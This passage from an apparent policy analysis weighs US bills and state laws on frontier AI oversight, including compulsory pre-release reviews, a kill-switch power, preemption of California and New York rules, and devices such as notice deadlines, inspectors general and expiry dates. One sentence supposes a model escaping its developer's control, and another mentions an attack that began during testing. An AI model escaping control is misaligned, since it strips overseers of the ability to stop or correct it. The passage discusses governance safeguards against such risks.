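Obernolte's H.R. 9363, one of two bills that would deal more directly with government testing, would write CAISI into law. It would provide $20 million a year, twice what the centre received in 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. The bill would protect the centre from closure but would not give it access to models that developers withhold.

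The American AI Security Act would make government access compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA covered models before release, and the agency would have 30 days to examine them, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

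That last rule protects developers from officials who delay without deciding, but it could also let a dangerous model through if the agency is understaffed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this problem in connection with a separate proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations, which would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A compromise would let officials extend the deadline once, provided they reported their reason to Congress.

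Other members want a stronger power to stop models. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, though Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face in July began in such a test. Pramila Jayapal's framework would require Congress to approve every AI company worth $1 billion or more, and again every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). That would give legislators a clear say, but votes on individual companies would also invite heavy lobbying.

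On November 19, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a bipartisan SAFE AI Act with compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and a targeted emergency power. Jacobs said Americans' safety should never depend on "a company's promise", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The three had not yet introduced a bill.

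The Federation of American Scientists proposes a more modest plan that would keep Executive Order 14409. It wants public criteria for trusted partners, and outside assessors to check the NSA's classified standards. The assessors would come from federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and cleared staff and take little outside work. Agencies would keep the final decision. The assessors would be independent of AI developers, but much less so of the Pentagon, which sponsors several of these centres and contains the NSA. They would be good at finding technical mistakes but badly placed to expose favouritism.

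### State laws and the fight over preemption

States have moved faster. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois had also passed a frontier safety bill by the time Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

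These laws bind developers, not federal agencies, so they cannot make agencies disclose the 2026 review framework. But they give another government its own source of information. If a model escaped its developer's control after a secret federal review, California could learn of it even if federal officials preferred not to disclose it.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would remove most of this by barring states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the Act's targets. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers, but they would depend on a federal system for their information.

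On November 19 Trahan proposed keeping state laws that protect people more than the federal bill does. The full text of that version was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Where the federal government is both a customer and a secret reviewer, it is unusually valuable to have a second regulator that is neither, although companies would prefer a single standard and complying with several costs money.

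The United Kingdom has less law on frontier models than California. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but ministers do not appear to have introduced a bill since. Parliament has already legislated for confidential reviews of sensitive takeovers. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers conduct these reviews within statutory time limits and must report figures on them to Parliament each year.

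### Five devices and what they cost

Publishing the rules, with the sensitive parts in a classified annex, would end the briefed companies' advantage and let allies and small developers see how the rules affect them. But officials will be tempted to move anything embarrassing into the annex. A statute could reduce that temptation by listing the only subjects the annex may cover, such as test questions, thresholds and unpatched flaws.

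If the law required officials to notify named committees within a fixed number of days, they could not choose whether Congress hears about a restriction. The FRONTIER Act's three-day deadline is short enough for members to object while it still matters. The law also has to specify what the notice must contain, or officials can send letters with as little detail as Hegseth's about Anthropic. Members who are notified may be unable to discuss what they learn, as happened to Senator Rockefeller, so the law should let them bring in cleared lawyers and technical advisers. That would raise the chance of a leak, because more people would know the secret.

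An inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from inside it, could read the correspondence that outsiders cannot. This would address the fear that officials are quietly favouring some developers. But ONCD is part of the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general, so Congress would have to create one or give the job to an inspector general from another agency. The defence secretary can also stop an inspector general's inquiry on national-security grounds, but must tell Congress. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

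Publishing basic figures would take little effort and would let people argue about the review with evidence. The obvious figures are how many models officials examined, how long each review took, and how many proposed partners they rejected. Such figures can mislead, as they did for the US foreign-surveillance court. For years its published totals showed that it approved nearly every application, which made it look as if it approved them automatically. In 2013 its presiding judge reported that, over three months, about a quarter of applications had changed substantially because of the court's questions. An AI review should therefore also count the changes officials asked for and how many of them developers made. Because so few companies build these models, even a bare total could reveal whose release was late. Publishing the figures after a delay of some months would lessen that problem.

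Expiry dates can stop powers and secrecy from outlasting the reasons for them. A legislature can set them for a restriction, the secrecy around a review, or the statute itself. The FRONTIER Act sets them for restrictions, but the secretary could renew a final order every 90 days without limit, and the emergency power has no end date. Much depends on what happens if legislators do nothing. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's power to amend certain technical rules runs for five years and then continues unless the European Parliament or the member states object. If an American law lapses unless Congress renews it, supporters of the power have to win a vote, but a useful law can also lapse because of an unrelated dispute. Congress has already had to keep the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats in force through short extensions.

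These devices also depend on each other. A committee that receives a notice can't tell whether 28 days was a long delay without counts to compare it with, and an inspector general can't judge whether officials broke the rules unless the rules are written down. If Congress could adopt only one device, published rules would be the best choice, because they cost little and the others depend on them.

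### Is Congress too slow?

There is good evidence that Congress legislates slowly on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Obernolte, who had written the draft they were based on, called the process "frustratingly slow". Between his first draft in June and the end of November, OpenAI released two generations of flagship models and the White House wrote its own review framework.

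A law would take time to put into practice. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in March 2027, officials would have until late August to write the main rules, and large developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The licensed assessments of the biggest companies might not start until late 2028. The process could take even longer. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that officials had not settled which cyber incidents were reportable four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting them.

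Divided government adds another delay. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so any law will need a fair number of Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

Still, Congress can work quickly. Obernolte and Trahan took seven weeks to turn their draft into a bill, which one supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan called "fast for Congress on anything". The CFIUS example suggests a better answer, which is that legislators do not need to write the parts of a law that must change quickly. They can leave officials to update a hacking test every month and write the rules on who decides, how long they have and whom they must tell, which will not go out of date when a new model appears.

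Deciding what to delegate is difficult. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold as technology changes but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, which seems quite likely, officials would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold. The restriction is presumably meant to keep regulators from reaching ever smaller companies. A better rule might let officials lower the threshold temporarily, with the reduction lapsing after a year unless Congress voted to keep it.

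### Authority in advance, review afterwards

Congress could go further and give officials a broad power to act first, as long as somebody reviewed the decision afterwards. FISA already works this way in emergencies. For AI, the commerce secretary might halt a release for two weeks on his own judgement, then need a judge's approval to extend the halt. In June 2026, this would have let the government act on the day it became worried and given Anthropic a ruling within the month.

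A declared emergency may never end. Congress tried to control presidents' standing emergency powers in the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which let it end an emergency by a vote the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled out that kind of vote in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so Congress now usually needs enough votes to override a veto. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later.

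An expiry date alone would not have prevented this, as the history of export controls shows. When the main export-control statute lapsed in 2001, presidents used their emergency powers to keep its rules in force until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. The lapse therefore made little practical difference to exporters.

An AI law would therefore need both an end date and a clause like the FRONTIER Act's ban on using other powers, written broadly enough that officials could not avoid it by changing their stated reason. It should also limit renewals. The secretary might extend an order once, for a total of six months, after which the restriction would end unless Congress voted to keep it. Six months is long enough for a developer to fix most flaws or for Congress to hold a hearing. By then newer models would probably have overtaken the restricted one, and officials would have to explain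 why it was still too dangerous to sell.
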